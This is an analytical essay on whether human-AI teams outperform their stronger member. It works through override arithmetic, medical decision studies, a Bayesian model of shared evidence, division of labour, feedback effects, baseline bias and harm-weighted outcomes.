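More than 90% of the effects in the update cannot show whether a team beats AI alone, because the researchers never tested the AI alone. The researchers who did may have chosen unusual tasks, such as ones where they already suspected the AI would win. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

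The automated process could also have introduced errors. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages: screening abstracts, reading full papers and extracting numbers. They call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. An AI agent built on a different company's models separately checked samples of the same size. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

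Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in about 10% of all papers. Missed studies are harder to detect. If the agents were wrong about 1% of the roughly 13,000 abstracts they rejected, they missed about 130 candidates. A sample of 30 would probably contain none of these. The two kinds of model may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy.

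### Rescued and spoiled answers

A useful person can make a good AI's answers less accurate. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. In the 26 where they disagree, the AI is right in 18 and the person in 8.

The person can therefore rescue at most 8 answers by overriding the AI, and can spoil as many as 18:

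| What the person does when they disagree | Rescued | Spoiled | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 4 | 9 | 85% |
| Always overrides | 8 | 18 | 80% |
| Overrides selectively | 6 | 2 | 94% |
| Overrides perfectly | 8 | 0 | 98% |

The selective person is no better at the task than the random one. They differ only in knowing when to override.

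Let r be the share of possible rescues that the person makes, and s the share of possible spoiled answers. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is the person's, and their errors are independent, the team beats the AI when

r / s > [a / (1 − a)] / [h / (1 − h)].

In this example the right-hand side is 9 / 4, so the person has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI's accuracy improves to 99% and the person's stays at 80%, the required ratio rises to about 25. Few people could be that selective without information the AI lacks, such as Meehl's broken leg.

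### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* It applies to teams that always accept an answer on which both partners agree. If the AI is the stronger partner, there is synergy exactly when the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they spoil its right ones. If the person is stronger, the AI has to correct the person more often than it misleads them.

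They applied this to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often doctors who had started with a wrong answer stayed wrong after seeing a correct one from the AI:

| Task | Doctors | AI | Team | Stayed wrong despite correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% |
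| Heart recordings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% |

Only the last three show synergy, and they are also the only ones in which doctors did better than the AI. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. With the MRI scans, doctors corrected 202 of the AI's wrong answers but replaced 238 of its right answers with wrong ones, so the team was less accurate than the AI alone.

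The four failures seem to have happened because doctors contradicted the AI even when it was right. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts show that doctors were willing to contradict it. In all four failures, doctors who had been right kept their answer at least 84% of the time when the AI was wrong.

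The order of events may have encouraged this, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The AI's answers were also simulated in five of the seven sets. The two sets that used a real AI system, for colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, had the largest gains over the better partner. With so few sets, that could be a coincidence, but doctors may find a real system's mistakes easier to recognise than simulated ones.

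### Help before replacement

In the override example, the AI and the person stay equally good. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines what happens as the AI improves while the person stays the same and keeps treating repeated evidence as new.

The model measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Let P be the information available to everyone beforehand, H the person's own and A the AI's, and let λ be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The team's expected squared error is

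1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A.

The first term is what the error would be if everything from the AI were new to the person. The second is the error added by counting shared evidence twice. The expected error is 1 / (P + H) for the person alone and 1 / (P + A) for the AI alone.

If P and H are both 1, the formulas give these turning points:

| Share of the AI's information the person already has | AI starts to help the person when A passes | AI does better alone when A passes |
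|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Synergy occurs only between the two turning points, so the AI has to become good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. With an overlap of 25%, the team is best until the AI has more than 2.5 times as much information as the person. With an overlap of 75%, the team is never best, because the person does better alone until the AI catches up, and the AI does better alone after that.

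In this model, replacing the person with the AI becomes the better choice only because the person keeps double-counting evidence they share with the AI. If they used the AI's information perfectly, their own evidence would always add something. Training people to notice shared evidence would therefore extend the period in which the team is best, as would building an AI to find what people tend to miss.

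Combining two sources can be very valuable when they rely on independent evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A patient flagged by only one of them, before the other has assessed the case, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. Two flags would therefore justify a treatment that is worth its side effects only when the disease is more likely than not, but a single flag would not.

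Correlated errors reduce this benefit. In the override example, there is nothing left to rescue once the correlation reaches two thirds.

Guo and colleagues argue that the real limit comes sooner, because a team doesn't know who is right and must rely on each partner's confidence. In their model, once the correlation passes a certain threshold, no rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are guessing. The principle is plausible, but their threshold is an approximation for partners who are barely better than chance. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, they report a threshold of 0.8, but their formula gives 3.2, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The result also doesn't cover teams that find a new answer through discussion.

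### Who has the last word

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This may partly explain why the results depended so much on whether the person or the AI was stronger. People tend to give their own judgement too much weight, as the doctors did with the MRI scans. This does little damage when the person is better than the AI, but it gives the person's answers too much influence when the AI is better.

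The pooled results therefore mainly cover one way of working together. Alternatively, a fixed formula can combine the person's and the AI's answers, as when forecasts are averaged, or each can do different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, compared with −0.24 for the rest, but the interval for the three ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

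Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the team did better than either people or the AI alone. In Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists commented on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then used the comments in its assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built an image classifier that also estimated how well a person would do on each picture. It classified a picture itself when its own confidence was higher than its estimate for the person, and otherwise passed the picture to the person. The team scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

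In the remaining experiment, by Lai and colleagues (2022), people edited summaries written by an AI. The AI's summaries scored 4.7 out of 7, the edited ones 5.5, and those people wrote themselves 5.8. People made the final edits in this unsuccessful design, whereas in both successful designs the AI made the final assessment or decided who would handle each case. Three experiments can't establish a rule, but the calculations from the radiology experiment also favoured giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist over showing radiologists the AI's predictions.

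The update offers more support. Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031) in teams that divided the work. The synergy result shows only that these teams did better than other teams relative to their stronger partner. Synergy of −0.1 is greater than −0.4, for example, but a team at −0.1 would still do worse than its stronger partner alone.

The pooled analysis also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests ten characteristics that make no difference, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Experiments with a division of labour may differ in other ways, such as having tasks that are easy to split. Randomly assigning teams to different ways of working on the same task would be a much better test.

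### Whether participants had a chance to learn

Most of these experiments tested people who had only just started using the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants answered 30 questions in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

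People can hardly learn when to override an AI under such conditions. In the override example, someone who answers 30 questions would see only two or three cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Even with feedback, they would learn very little from so few cases about what the AI's mistakes look like.

Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback, and with and without explanations of the AI's advice:

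| What participants received | Average g for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The bottom two rows show the clearest difference. An explanation can make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. This might be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations in 2024, since they pooled studies where explanations helped with studies where explanations did harm.

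The evidence for this is still weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and is based on only 24 effects. No study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason. The direction of the effect did stay the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each characteristic in the original analysis, one at a time.

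They also examined three studies that recorded every answer. When participants had useful signals about the AI's reliability, they learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. This brings a team's score closer to the AI's, but the team won't beat the AI unless people also learn to recognise its mistakes.

Feedback may also be hard to provide outside a laboratory. Clinicians often never get it, and a forecaster may have to wait years.

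### Whether the better partner is a fair baseline

Comparing a team with its better partner assumes that someone could have chosen that partner in advance, but often nobody knows who is better until the experiment is over. Suppose a person scores 75% on each of two tasks, while an AI scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second. Their team scores 84% and 74%. The team scores below the better partner on both tasks, yet it averages 79%, while the person and the AI each average 75%. Someone who had to choose one arrangement for both tasks without knowing these scores would do best with the team.

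The 2024 averages follow a similar pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 and may have beaten AI alone by 0.30, but they lost to the better of the two. This is a good argument for teams when nobody has tested the AI on the task, but a much weaker one after testing, because people can then give each task to whichever partner does it better.

Picking the better partner after seeing the results can also bias the comparison. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and each one's measured average has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two averages will, on average, be about 1.7 points too high. A team exactly as good as its members would then seem about 1.7 points worse than the higher-scoring partner.

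With 50 participants in each group and an equally uncertain score for the AI, this bias would be about 0.08 in Hedges' g. That could account for part of the average of −0.23, but not for most of the −0.54 when the AI was stronger. The bias could be larger in experiments with few questions, and Vaccaro and colleagues mention one that used only 15 images. But an AI that was lucky with those images would also have given its partner better advice. Researchers could avoid the problem by using half the questions to identify the better partner and the other half to compare it with the team.

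### Outcomes other than accuracy

Even where synergy exists, it may not be worth having. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that the usual definition ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. If a person spends five minutes checking each case and prevents one error in every 100, each prevented error takes more than eight hours of work. The definition also ignores how well the team performs, so a team can show synergy and still perform poorly, as long as it does slightly better than either partner alone. A team can also do better overall while doing worse for one group of patients.

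A team can also be worth having without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be useful if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and one of them does 100 times as much harm as each of the others. If an ordinary error counts as 1 unit of harm, the total is 109. A person who prevents the most harmful error but adds 20 ordinary ones leaves the team with 29 errors and 29 units of harm. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, this team would count as worse than the AI alone, although it does almost three quarters less harm.
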